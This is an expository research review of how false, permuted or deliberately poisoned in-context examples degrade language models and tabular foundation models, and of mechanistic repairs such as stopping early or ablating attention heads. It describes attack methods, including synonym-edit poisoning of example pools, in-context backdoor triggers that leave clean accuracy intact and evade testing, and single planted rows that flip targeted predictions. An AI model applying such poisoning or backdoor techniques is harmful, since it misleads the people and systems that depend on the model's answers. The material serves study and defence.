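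However, a model's score on this test can improve even if it hasn't learned the reversed rule. Without examples, a model that uses labels in their ordinary sense gets most flipped questions wrong, so examples that merely reduced it to guessing would raise its score. The small models may have learned the reversed rule, or they may have become less confident in the usual one, as Llama-3.1-8B seems to have done.

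These newer results cast doubt on a fixed size threshold. With swapped labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's performance on film reviews fell far more than the slight average drop that Wei and colleagues saw in small models, although the prompts and tasks differed. Krishna Kumar's experiments stop at 12 billion parameters and Liu's at 8 billion, so these results don't cover the largest current models.

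### Deeper models and true but misleading context

One kind of misleading context had to be repeated more times before larger models gave a wrong answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, asked three versions of GPT-2 to complete the sentence "Rafael Nadal's best sport is". All three answered "tennis". Li and colleagues then put copies of a true sentence, that Nadal is not good at playing basketball, before the unfinished one. The 12-layer model switched to "basketball" after two copies, the 24-layer model after eight and the 36-layer model after eleven.

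They explain this with a simplified transformer that does the equivalent of gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction that developers use to train models. The model starts from a remembered answer, and each layer moves it a little towards the examples. With $L$ layers and $n$ examples in each training prompt, the best step size is roughly proportional to $1/(nL)$. A deeper model takes more and smaller steps, which the misleading examples disturb less. Li and colleagues prove that its error rate is at most

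$$c_1 - c_2\left(1-\frac{a}{L}\right)^L,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants and $a$ grows with the number of misleading examples and shrinks as $n$ grows.

More layers lower this limit, but most of the benefit comes from the first 12. If $a$ is 0.5, the expression $(1-a/L)^L$ is 0.500 for one layer, 0.600 for 12 and 0.604 for 36. So the formula predicts the right direction but can't account for the large difference between the 12-layer and 36-layer versions of GPT-2. The deeper versions are also wider and have more parameters, and any of these differences might have helped.

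This result is compatible with the flipped-label experiments because the two kinds of prompt call for different responses. The sentence about basketball is true but gives no reason to change the answer, so a model that reads "not good at" correctly will ignore it, whoever sent the prompt. Eight reversed labels are evidence for a different answer, and only outside information can show whether that evidence is good. A large model could easily be better than a small one both at ignoring the basketball sentence and at learning the reversed labels.

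The theories also define size differently. Shi and colleagues increase the number of features a model can use, while Li and colleagues increase the number of layers that process the examples. A larger language model has more of both, so neither theory alone predicts whether it will be more robust.

### Training that increases reliance on context

Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much they follow their prompts. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. They put eight one-sentence "documents", written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, before each training question. None, four or all eight of these were relevant and supported the correct answer, and the rest came from another subject.

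They then tested each model on new questions with no context, eight supporting sentences, or eight conflicting sentences that pointed to a plausible wrong answer. The table shows average accuracy (%) for models trained with zero and with eight relevant sentences.

| Model | No context: 0 → 8 | Supporting context: 0 → 8 | Conflicting context: 0 → 8 | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.6 → 23.2 | 47.7 → 73.8 | 25.6 → 8.9 | 61% |
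| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.6 → 37.0 | 68.5 → 79.6 | 32.2 → 17.7 | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 → 49.1 | 81.2 → 87.8 | 39.0 → 22.3 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.6 → 55.9 | 84.1 → 89.7 | 41.5 → 23.5 | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.7 → 58.4 | 86.3 → 89.8 | 43.0 → 28.5 | 19% |

Training with relevant sentences made every model more accurate with supporting context and less accurate with conflicting context. Accuracy without context also fell, although the drop was not statistically significant for Qwen3-8B.

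The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of prompts with conflicting context at which the two kinds of training do equally well, if every question comes with context. Below that share, training with relevant sentences is better. The break-even share falls from 61% for the smallest model to 19% for the largest. Larger models already used supporting context well, so training with relevant sentences added only 3.5 points for Qwen3-14B, but it still lowered that model's score by 14.5 points when the context was misleading.

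Qwen3-14B gained more from supporting context and lost more from conflicting context after training with relevant sentences than after training with irrelevant ones. After training with irrelevant sentences, supporting context raised its accuracy by 21.6 points over no context, and conflicting context lowered it by 21.7. After training with relevant sentences, the gain was 31.4 points and the loss was 29.9. Four relevant sentences had almost the same effect as eight. Accuracy was again 89.8% with supporting context and fell to 30.2% with conflicting context.

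Before this training, Qwen3-14B scored 63.5% without context, 85.4% with supporting context and 36.9% with conflicting context. Training with irrelevant sentences raised all three averages, including a 6-point gain with conflicting context. At least for this model, then, training somewhat improved resistance to bad context without reducing accuracy on good context.

These sentences state facts and are not demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't measure how models respond to false labels. Training also encouraged the models to rely on context, because every relevant sentence in the training data supported the correct answer.

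### When context replaces knowledge in the weights

Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that useful context reduces how much a model has to store in its weights. Similarly, a student who can bring notes to an exam needs to memorise less, but will do worse if the notes are missing or wrong.

They make this precise by defining $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ as the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the expected error at or below $\rho$, given context of size $k$. For any longer context $m$ that contains the shorter one, they prove that

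$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho).$$

A model with a longer context never needs more information in its weights than one with a shorter context, because it can ignore the extra text and do what the other model did. If the extra text contains the answer, the model may need much less. This proves only that the weights can hold less, and a model could still learn the material in full. The evidence that models rely on the context instead comes from the experiments.

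In one of these, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from scratch on the same total amount of text from books, with context windows from 512 to about 32,000 tokens. Accuracy on questions without supporting text peaked at a window of about 2,000 tokens and declined with longer windows. The largest model had only 750 million parameters, so the best window for a modern language model could be very different.

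In another experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny models, with at most 7.5 million parameters, on four kinds of puzzle and varied the number of worked examples in each training prompt. At test time, the examples followed either the correct rule or a consistent false one. For instance, when the correct rule turned 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, the false examples left both digits unchanged.

Models trained with more examples depended on them more in operations with binary digits and rearrangements of letters, and their accuracy fell towards random guessing when the examples were false. The effect was stronger in the larger of these tiny models. But on digit-by-digit arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each sum, the number of training examples made no difference. On a Caesar cipher, which shifts every digit by the same amount, it made a difference only with the longest prompts.

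Uzunoglu and colleagues think that models come to depend on examples when copying a rule from the prompt is easier than storing it. They estimated difficulty from the average size of the weight-update signal (the gradient) during training. On the two tasks where dependence grew, the gradient shrank as they added examples. It showed no significant fall on the arithmetic or the cipher. This fits their explanation, but four tasks are too few to confirm it, and the gradient measures difficulty only indirectly.

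These results may be compatible with the theory of Li and colleagues, in which longer training prompts make a model more robust. In that theory, a model that has trained on many examples gives each one less weight, so a few misleading examples do little harm. Uzunoglu and colleagues increased the number of examples in both the training and test prompts, which removes that advantage. Li and colleagues also assume that the model's remembered answer stays equally good however long the training prompts are, but Uzunoglu and colleagues found that it can get worse.

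Another experiment links the effect to attention. Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with eight relevant sentences on the three smallest Qwen3 models. In one version they updated only the attention weights, and in another only the feed-forward weights (the rest of each layer). The attention-trained models were 2 to 9 points more accurate than the feed-forward-trained ones with supporting context, and 6 to 12 points less accurate with conflicting context.

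## Where in the model does the damage arise, and can it be removed without losing the gain?

If false examples act on a model mainly through attention, switching off a few attention heads might remove the damage without affecting anything else. When Halawi and colleagues removed about 1% of the heads in GPT-J, the accuracy gap between correct and false examples shrank by more than a third, and accuracy with correct examples barely fell. Researchers studying newer models have since found that very similar heads are useful, so removing them may reduce accuracy more on other tasks.

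### Reading an answer from a middle layer

Halawi and colleagues needed to see what a model would answer partway through its computation. They used the logit lens, which a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, described in 2020. It applies the model's usual output steps to an earlier layer. If $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers for the prompt's last token after layer $\ell$, the scores (logits) for the possible next tokens are

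$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell).$$

Here LayerNorm is the normalising step and $W_U$ is the final matrix. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives a probability for each token.

The main alternative to the logit lens is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover the answer from $h_\ell$. Probes often succeed on easy tasks even when the model doesn't use the information they find. The logit lens needs no training and finds an answer only if the layer already holds it in a form the model's output step can decode, so it can miss answers stored in another form.

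Halawi and colleagues also corrected for models that favour one label regardless of input. With two classes, they counted an answer as right if the true label's probability was above its median over the data set. Without this correction, accuracy in the early layers was much noisier and sometimes no better than guessing, although the main pattern still appeared on most data sets. An operator who reads single answers from a middle layer should therefore expect noisier results than the averages below.

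The experiments covered 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters, three of them trained to follow instructions. The 14 data sets involved sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, sentence inference and news or encyclopedia topics. In a toy task called Unnatural, the models classified objects into three categories: "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal". For each model and data set, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations.

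### Critical layers and overthinking

In the early layers, correct and permuted labels led to about the same accuracy. In later layers, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with permuted ones. Halawi and colleagues use the term "critical layers" for the layers where this split happens. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the accuracy gap reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two data sets. In Llama-2-7B, the split came between layers 13 and 17.

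They call the later decline overthinking, because a middle layer gives better answers than the last one. With permuted labels, GPT-J did better on all but one data set when they stopped it after layer 16, and Llama-2-7B did better on all 14 when they stopped it after layer 19. Random and half-correct labels produced the same pattern.

Stopping early helped other models less consistently. Pythia-12B improved on 11 of 16 tasks, counting two toy tasks. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 formats for the film reviews. Accuracy rose and then fell in ten of them but not in four others, and the remaining format worked badly even with correct labels.

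### Switching off the late layers

To find out whether the attention heads or the feed-forward parts were responsible, Halawi and colleagues switched off each in turn in the late layers of three models. The table gives average accuracy (%) over the 14 data sets.

| Model | Labels | Full model | No late attention | No late feed-forward | No late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
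| GPT2-XL | Correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | Permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | Permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, switching off the late attention heads raised accuracy by 10.2 points with permuted labels and lowered it by 1.1 points with correct ones. By the break-even formula, switching them off raises overall accuracy once more than about 10% of prompts have permuted labels. This threshold is rough because each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the true loss with correct labels could be zero or several points.

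GPT2-XL benefited more modestly from the same cut, gaining 4 points with permuted labels and losing almost no accuracy with correct ones. The cut did not help GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, whose accuracy fell slightly with both kinds of label. Removing GPT-NeoX's late layers altogether raised both scores by less than a point, which is within the margin of error.

Even in GPT-J, most of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels arises before the late layers. With every layer after the 16th removed, accuracy was still 16.3 points higher with correct labels, which is 58% of the full model's gap. Accuracy with correct labels was 64.0%, close to the full model's. The first 16 layers therefore produce nearly all of the benefit but also most of the harm, so removing the later layers leaves most of the harm in place.

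### False induction heads

Models complete repeated text partly through induction heads. If "Llama 0" appeared earlier in a document and "Llama" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "0" and makes it more likely as the next token. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do the same with false labels. They expected such a head to attend to labels in the demonstrations, especially those that follow inputs of the same class as the question, and to make those labels more likely as the answer. For example, if the demonstrations label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and the question is "beet", the head would attend to those three labels and make "sport" more likely.

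They scored each head $h$ on the first two properties:

$$PM^h = \sum_{\text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} \text{Att}^h(x,y_i).$$

$\text{Att}^h(x,y_i)$ is the head's attention to label $y_i$ when the model reaches the question $x$, and $K$ is the number of classes. With three classes, a head that puts 60% of its attention on same-class labels and 10% on labels from the other two classes scores $0.6 - 0.1/2 = 0.55$. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a balanced set of labels scores zero. Scores were low in the early layers of all three models and rose around the critical layers.

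Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores on the toy task. Over the 14 real data sets, this narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy with correct labels by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. The five heads also had the third property. In the logit lens, their outputs alone raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the true label's, while random heads favoured neither.

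Surprisingly, heads chosen on vegetables and sports also affected news topics and film reviews. But the effect varied widely between data sets, which the averages don't show. Removing the heads raised accuracy with correct labels by 2.4 points on news topics but lowered it by 6 on Ethos, a hate-speech data set. When only half the labels were false, which is closer to an ordinary labelling mistake, removing the heads closed just 15% of the gap and lowered accuracy with correct labels by 2.4 points. The figures for how much of the gap closed are also averages of percentages, so data sets with small gaps can distort them. On one paraphrase task, removing five random heads appeared to close 47% of the gap for random labels.

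The gap is the gain plus the damage, $G + D$. Closing 39% of it doesn't show whether the repaired model does better with false examples than with no examples, which is what matters to an operator who could discard the false examples.

Halawi and colleagues suggest that the gap may not have closed fully because they missed some of the components responsible, or because setting a head to zero disturbed later layers that normally receive output from it.

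### Evidence from newer models

Wynn and colleagues report overthinking on all their tasks, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and versions of both trained further to improve their middle layers. They prefer stopping early to deleting heads, partly because it saves computation, and they use a confidence threshold to choose the stopping point for each question.

Liu found a more abrupt version in Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, using prompts whose eight examples all said "cat" before a question about a dog. In layers 9 to 11, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" almost every time, but by layer 14 it never did. With balanced, correct labels, the share of prompts where "dog" ranked higher also fell, from about 100% to 49%, so the last layers hurt performance on good prompts too. However, this score covers only questions about dogs, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every question would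 also get 100%. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model had worked out the right answer.

False rules may also act through feed-forward parts. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models demonstrations of pseudoscientific rules and then asked questions that called for the true answer. They searched the last 12 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers for feed-forward units that became more active with the demonstrations and favoured the false answer. The strongest candidates were in the last three layers. On new questions, they reset the top 50 units to the values they had without demonstrations. This moved the margin between the true and false answers by only 0.07, which raises the odds of the true answer by about 7% if the margin is a difference in logits, as seems likely. The search skipped the first 24 layers, so it can't show that the harm begins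 late.

Their benchmark shows that the problem persists in leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 49.6% of the time and the false rule's answer 40.4%. Outside researchers can't apply the logit lens to this closed model, so whether it overthinks in the same sense is unknown.

### When the strange rule is the right one

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3. They counted 7 as correct because it follows the rule in the examples. All six models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to add the extra one and did better with more examples.

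This looks like overthinking when viewed through the logit lens. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, prompts with ordinary sums and prompts with off-by-one sums produced similar scores up to about layer 25, after which the scores diverged. Ye and colleagues traced the change to heads that work together much as induction heads do. As the model reads each example, one group of heads detects that the given answer differs from the expected one. At the question, a second group retrieves this information and applies the same change to the new sum. They call this function induction, because the heads carry over an operation (add one) rather than just copying a token. Different heads contribute different parts of the change. For example, one promotes the number one greater than the ordinary answer, while another promotes all higher digits.

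With 16 examples, Gemma-2-9B got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. Ye and colleagues replaced the output of six function induction heads with their output on ordinary sums. Off-by-one accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Setting the heads' output to zero had the same effect, but replacing the output of six random heads changed little.

Under their scoring, this destroyed a skill the model had learned from the prompt. If they had counted 6 as the right answer to 3+3, it would have been a perfect repair, restoring every true sum with six of the 672 heads.

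The same six heads also help with more practical tasks, including a Caesar cipher and addition in base 8, where 13+35 is 50. Removing them substantially lowered accuracy on both. In base-8 addition, the heads both cause and prevent errors. When no digit needed to change from the ordinary base-10 answer, the model still changed one in 7 of 100 sums, and removing the heads fixed all seven. When digits did need to change, the model got only 16 or 14 of 100 sums right, depending on the type of sum, and none without the heads.

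Ye and colleagues discuss false demonstrations and warn that deleting either kind of head may damage useful abilities. But the two experiments don't show that the heads are identical, because Halawi and colleagues removed heads from GPT-J and Ye and colleagues removed them from Gemma-2-9B. Nobody has yet measured both effects from one deletion.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides a closer match by tracing how models learn arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers first mark each label with the class of the sentence before it. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the class of the question with these marks and copy the matching labels. These upper-layer heads have the three properties of a false induction head, because they attend to labels, select them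 by class and promote the ones they find. But the labels in this task are correct, and the model could not learn them without the copying.

To test this, Gao and Gao ran the model on a second prompt with "foo" and "bar" swapped. They copied over only the label information that heads in layers 21 to 29 read, which produced 86% of the full effect of the swap. The mechanism does not depend on whether the labels are true.

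In Qwen3-4B, the effect is also spread across many heads. No head adds more than 0.2 to the log-odds, and a typical answer needs a shift of 1.3, so at least seven heads must contribute. Removing five heads would probably achieve less than it did in GPT-J, and removing all ninety would be far riskier.

Liu's experiments on Pythia-1B, another 16-layer model, tested removal on both kinds of prompt. Liu first inserted the output of four heads from a correctly labeled prompt into the "cat" prompt, which restored 88% of the lost probability of "dog". This isn't a usable repair, because it requires a correct version of the prompt. Liu then zeroed the heads that most directly promoted the wrong label, but the model still almost never answered "dog", and accuracy on the balanced prompts fell. These heads seem to promote whatever labels the examples contain, and other heads can take over when they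 are removed.

### Does the cheap repair work only on familiar tasks?

All 14 data sets that Halawi and colleagues tested use labels with ordinary meanings, such as "positive" or "sports". A model that loses some of its ability to copy labels can still use what those words mean, which it could not do with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". When Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, they found that the copying heads carried the part of the answer that followed the demonstrations, while the part that followed the words' meaning came from elsewhere in the model.

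Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the film-review examples and kept the labels false. A middle layer gave better answers than guessing with the usual words but not with the letters, although accuracy still fell in later layers. They take this as evidence that a model given permuted labels isn't simply learning new names for the classes. The result also shows that the better answers in the middle layers came from knowing what "positive" means. Stopping early can recover that knowledge but not a rule that exists only in the prompt.

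In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact description of the task from the examples to the question. They conclude that function vector heads drive few-shot accuracy. Deleting heads that only copy might therefore reduce accuracy little, even on new tasks. But in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025), removing induction heads lowered accuracy on ordinary prompts more than removing heads that attend to the previous token. Removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy more only when the correct label was missing from the examples, leaving nothing to copy.

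Removing heads can also cause harm that accuracy on classification tasks doesn't measure. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, removed heads that copy single tokens and found that models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. A user who needs an exact quotation or a serial number would notice this change, even though a sentiment test wouldn't detect it.

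Switching off late heads probably avoids a large loss of accuracy with correct examples only on tasks that the model can already do. Even a small share of unfamiliar tasks could make the average loss much larger. Suppose that switching off GPT-J's late heads lowers accuracy with correct examples by 30 points on one task in ten, because those tasks use arbitrary labels, and by 1.1 points on the rest. The average loss rises to 4.0 points. If the gain with false examples stays at 10.2 points, switching off the heads improves overall accuracy only when more than 28% of prompts contain false examples, up from 10%.

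An operator could limit that loss by switching the heads off only on tasks where the model does well without examples. But those are also the tasks where discarding the examples loses the least accuracy, and the operator can do that without knowing which heads to switch off.

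## How much damage can deliberately poisoned examples do?

The false demonstrations in the experiments so far were mostly random errors or a uniform swap of labels. An attacker can instead search for the examples that do the most harm. On Llama-2-7B, random labels lowered average accuracy across five tasks by 14 points, while replacing at most five words per example, without changing any labels, lowered it by 57 points. Other attacks control the answers to a few chosen questions and leave average accuracy almost unchanged. The damage depends on what the attacker can edit, how many examples they control and what they know about the model.

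### Small edits to correctly labelled examples

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the 57-point loss from an attack called ICLPoison. The attacker can edit examples in a shared pool but doesn't know which model will use them, what questions users will ask or how many examples each prompt will contain. The attacker keeps the labels and changes up to five words, characters or tokens per example, few enough that a person checking the pool might not notice.

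He et al. first added random noise to the activations of Llama-2-7B. Noise in all layers hurt accuracy more than noise in only the layer that best summarised the task. They then looked for edits to the examples that shifted a model's activations in every layer.

The table gives average accuracy (%) over the paper's five classification data sets, calculated from its results. Each prompt had five demonstrations. In the last column, every example in the pool had some words replaced by synonyms.

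| Model | Correct examples | Random labels | Synonym edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 66.2 | 51.8 | 13.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 64.5 | 55.6 | 12.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 68.1 | 54.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 72.3 | 57.9 | 15.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.0 | 74.5 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 | 81.5 | 75.1 |

The four open models ended up with accuracy far below chance, which is 25% to 50% on tasks with two to four classes. They must have either consistently chosen wrong labels or given answers that matched no label. The difference matters because software can easily reject an answer that isn't one of the labels.

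He et al. reported that poisoned examples reduced the accuracy of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by about 10%. For GPT-4, the drop varied with the task and the kind of edit made to the examples, from 4 points on classifying emotions in tweets to 16 points on judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

Some of GPT-4's resilience may be due to the attacker knowing less about it. For each open model in the table, He and colleagues computed the edits on that same model, which gives the attacker more knowledge than their scenario allows. For the two closed models, they had to compute the edits on Llama-2-7B. Edits computed on Llama-2-7B lowered other open models' accuracy on film reviews by more than 30 points, compared with 63 to 71 points for edits computed on the models themselves. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

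The drops in the table are measured from accuracy with correct examples, so they equal the gain plus the damage, $G + D$. If correct examples had raised GPT-4's accuracy by 10 points, the edits would have done little more than cancel that gain. For the small models, whose scores fell below chance, most of the drop is probably damage.

Few attackers control a whole pool of examples. He and colleagues found that editing a random tenth of the film reviews lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy by more than 7 points, and editing a fifth lowered it by 15. When a tenth of the pool is edited and each prompt has five demonstrations, 41% of prompts contain at least one edited example. If the prompts without edited examples lost no accuracy, those with them lost about 17 points on average.

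With random labels, Llama-2-7B lost 29.5 points on the emotion data, although He et al. describe the loss as less than 7 points, which is true for film reviews.

### Backdoors

A backdoor leaves a model working normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *ICLShield* (2025) defines the attacker's goal as making the model give the attacker's chosen answer to every input with the trigger and the correct answer to every other input.

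Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, created backdoors using only correctly labelled demonstrations. Their attacker is much more powerful than ICLPoison's. The attacker writes all the demonstrations and knows the allowed labels, while users only submit questions. In one version, the attacker puts a trigger in some of the negative examples to make the model call any review containing it negative. The table shows the results for film reviews as percentages. The last column counts only reviews that weren't negative to begin with.

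| Model | Ordinary reviews, clean examples | Ordinary reviews, poisoned examples | Reviews with trigger called negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 78.4 | 72.9 | 96.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 90.9 | 90.3 | 98.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 91.2 | 91.3 | 99.8 |
| OPT-30B | 94.5 | 94.1 | 85.2 |
| Falcon-40B | 89.5 | 89.4 | 93.5 |

All the models except GPT-Neo-1.3B lost less than a point of accuracy on ordinary reviews. A developer who tested the poisoned prompt on such reviews would see nothing unusual, and checking the labels wouldn't reveal the attack either. If one review in a thousand contained the trigger, the backdoor could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

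A phrase that appears only in negative examples is evidence that a review is negative, so the examples give the model no basis for ignoring it.

In a second version, the trigger is the wording of the template around the examples and the question, so the attacker doesn't have to alter what the user types. Zhao and colleagues report an average success rate of 95.0% across three data sets on OPT models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters.

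That average may include some ordinary mistakes. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the models chose the target label without an attack. On a data set of offensive tweets, the OPT models were only 72% to 77% accurate with clean examples, so they might have chosen the target label fairly often anyway. On film reviews, where most of the models were about 90% accurate, ordinary mistakes can explain only a small part of the effect.

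### The prompt as a training set under attack

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies how few poisoned examples an attacker needs, using a task simple enough for a proof. Each prompt contains 40 examples. Each example pairs a list $x$ of 20 random numbers with an answer $y$, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples to compute $y$ for a new $x$. The attacker knows the model and the whole prompt, and wants the model to give a particular wrong answer.

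The proof covers a simplified transformer with one attention layer, which learns to do the equivalent of one step of gradient descent. For $M$ examples, its prediction has the form

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}}),$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on training. Each example contributes one term, and nothing limits the size of that term. Whatever the other 39 examples contain, some value of a single $y_i$ will produce any answer the attacker wants. Anwar and colleagues prove that changing a single $x_i$ also works, provided its label isn't zero.

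However, the planted label may be easy to spot. If $c$ is 1, an attacker needs a label about nine times larger than usual to move the prediction by the size of a typical answer. An attacker can't enlarge a label when the only options are "positive" and "negative", so the part of the proof about labels doesn't apply to classification.

Anwar and colleagues then attacked ordinary eight-layer transformers built like GPT-2 and trained on the same task. Changing the input of one example was enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's target, but an attacker who could change only labels generally had to change several examples. Adding layers did not consistently make the models more robust to these attacks.

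This seems to contradict the theory of Li and colleagues, which predicts that deeper models are more robust and that a few misleading examples hardly change the error rate. But Li and colleagues draw the misleading examples from a fixed distribution, whereas Anwar and colleagues tune them to each model. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, longer prompts helped against a fixed number of altered examples, but not when altered examples made up a fixed share of the prompt. A longer prompt therefore offers little protection if an attacker controls a tenth of the pool its examples come from.

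Training the models on attacked prompts made them much more robust. Models trained against three altered examples also resisted attacks that altered seven. Adding 100,000 steps of this training after 500,000 ordinary steps worked about as well as using attacked prompts from the start. Accuracy on clean prompts fell very little after training against altered inputs, but fell moderately after training against altered labels.

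The task itself probably helps keep the damage small. Its answers contain no noise, so 20 unaltered examples are enough to work out the 20 weights exactly. With seven of the 40 examples altered, the remaining 33 all fit the same rule. A model can in principle find that rule and discard the examples that don't fit it. This check isn't possible with a handful of labelled tweets, because several rules may fit the same labels.

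*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to a transformer that learns from a record of past actions and rewards. During training, simulated attackers corrupt the rewards while the model learns to choose the best action anyway.

Anwar and colleagues also found that altered examples designed for one of the larger transformers usually failed to force the same answer from another that differed only in its random starting weights. Examples designed for the simplified transformer also failed to force the chosen answer from the GPT-2-style models, but they still caused large errors. An attacker who only wants wrong answers therefore needs to know less about the model than one who wants a particular answer.

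### One planted row in a table

Tabular foundation models use in-context learning to read labelled rows of a table and predict the label of a new row, without being trained on the task. A bank could give such a model its past loans, marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and ask whether a new applicant is likely to repay. If the rows come from a live database, anyone who can edit the database can change the next prediction.

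In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested two recent models, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5. The attacker knows the details of one future case and can overwrite rows in the database, but needs no knowledge of the model. Alparslan replaced one to five randomly chosen rows, at most 1.2% of the total, with copies of that case carrying the wrong label.

Across 30 data sets with two classes, one planted row reversed an average of 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. It reversed almost none on a few data sets and at least half on most. Three planted rows reversed almost all correct predictions.

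To check that the wrong label was responsible, Alparslan repeated the test with copies carrying the true label. These reversed only one correct prediction in the whole study, and a single true copy corrected 79% of TabICL's original mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's. The models followed the closest evidence, whether it was true or false. When the table already contained a genuine duplicate of the case with the right label, one false copy never outweighed it.

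Predictions for other cases hardly changed. Alparslan measured how well the models ranked these cases using the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC changed by at most 0.001 on average, far too little for routine monitoring to detect.

TabPFN's final step is a weighted vote, in which a label's probability is the total weight of the rows with that label. When one planted row reversed a prediction, that row had only 31% of the weight on average. Genuine rows with the wrong label had another 45%, about four times their share before the attack, so the planted row also changed the other rows' weights. With three planted rows, the wrong label received about 96% of the weight. A system that accepts any answer above a confidence threshold would probably accept the wrong label in this case.

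### Are trained models safer?

Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows. One planted row reversed 98.7% of the correct predictions made by a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It reversed 52% for CatBoost, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, and 1.8% for logistic regression, which fits one weight per column.

The random forest's result is probably due to how its trees are trained. Each tree normally trains on a random sample that includes any given row about 63% of the time, and keeps splitting until it has separated the labels. A tree whose sample includes the false copy will usually give the matching case the false label, so about 63% of the trees vote for the wrong answer. Logistic regression can't make an exception for one row among thousands, which protects it here but also prevents it from learning many real patterns.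 Its average AUC without an attack was 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN.

The random forest is an exception to what otherwise looks like the familiar trade-off between learning more and resisting false examples. Without an attack, it was less accurate than both tabular foundation models, and it was also much easier to mislead. How a method uses nearby examples seems to matter more than its overall accuracy. The comparison can't rank the methods in general, because Alparslan selected data sets on which TabICL and TabPFN did well.

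Poisoned data also affects in-context models sooner. A false row affects a random forest only after retraining, but it affects TabICL at the next prediction. The attacker can then delete the row, leaving no trace in the model's weights.

### Which rows, and how many?

Attacks that aim to lower accuracy across the whole table do much less damage. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) flipped the labels of the most central rows, which according to Alparslan lowered average accuracy by a few percentage points. Judged by average accuracy alone, this attack looks more harmful than Alparslan's, which barely affects the average but usually succeeds against its target.

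*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of attack on two data sets of network traffic, where the models had to tell ordinary connections from malicious ones. Each model read 2,000 labelled rows. On one data set, with 5% of the labels corrupted, TabPFN-2.5 was 99.9% accurate and TabICL 99.1%. With 20% corrupted, TabPFN-2.5 still scored 98.9%, while TabICL averaged 88.2% and varied a lot between trials.

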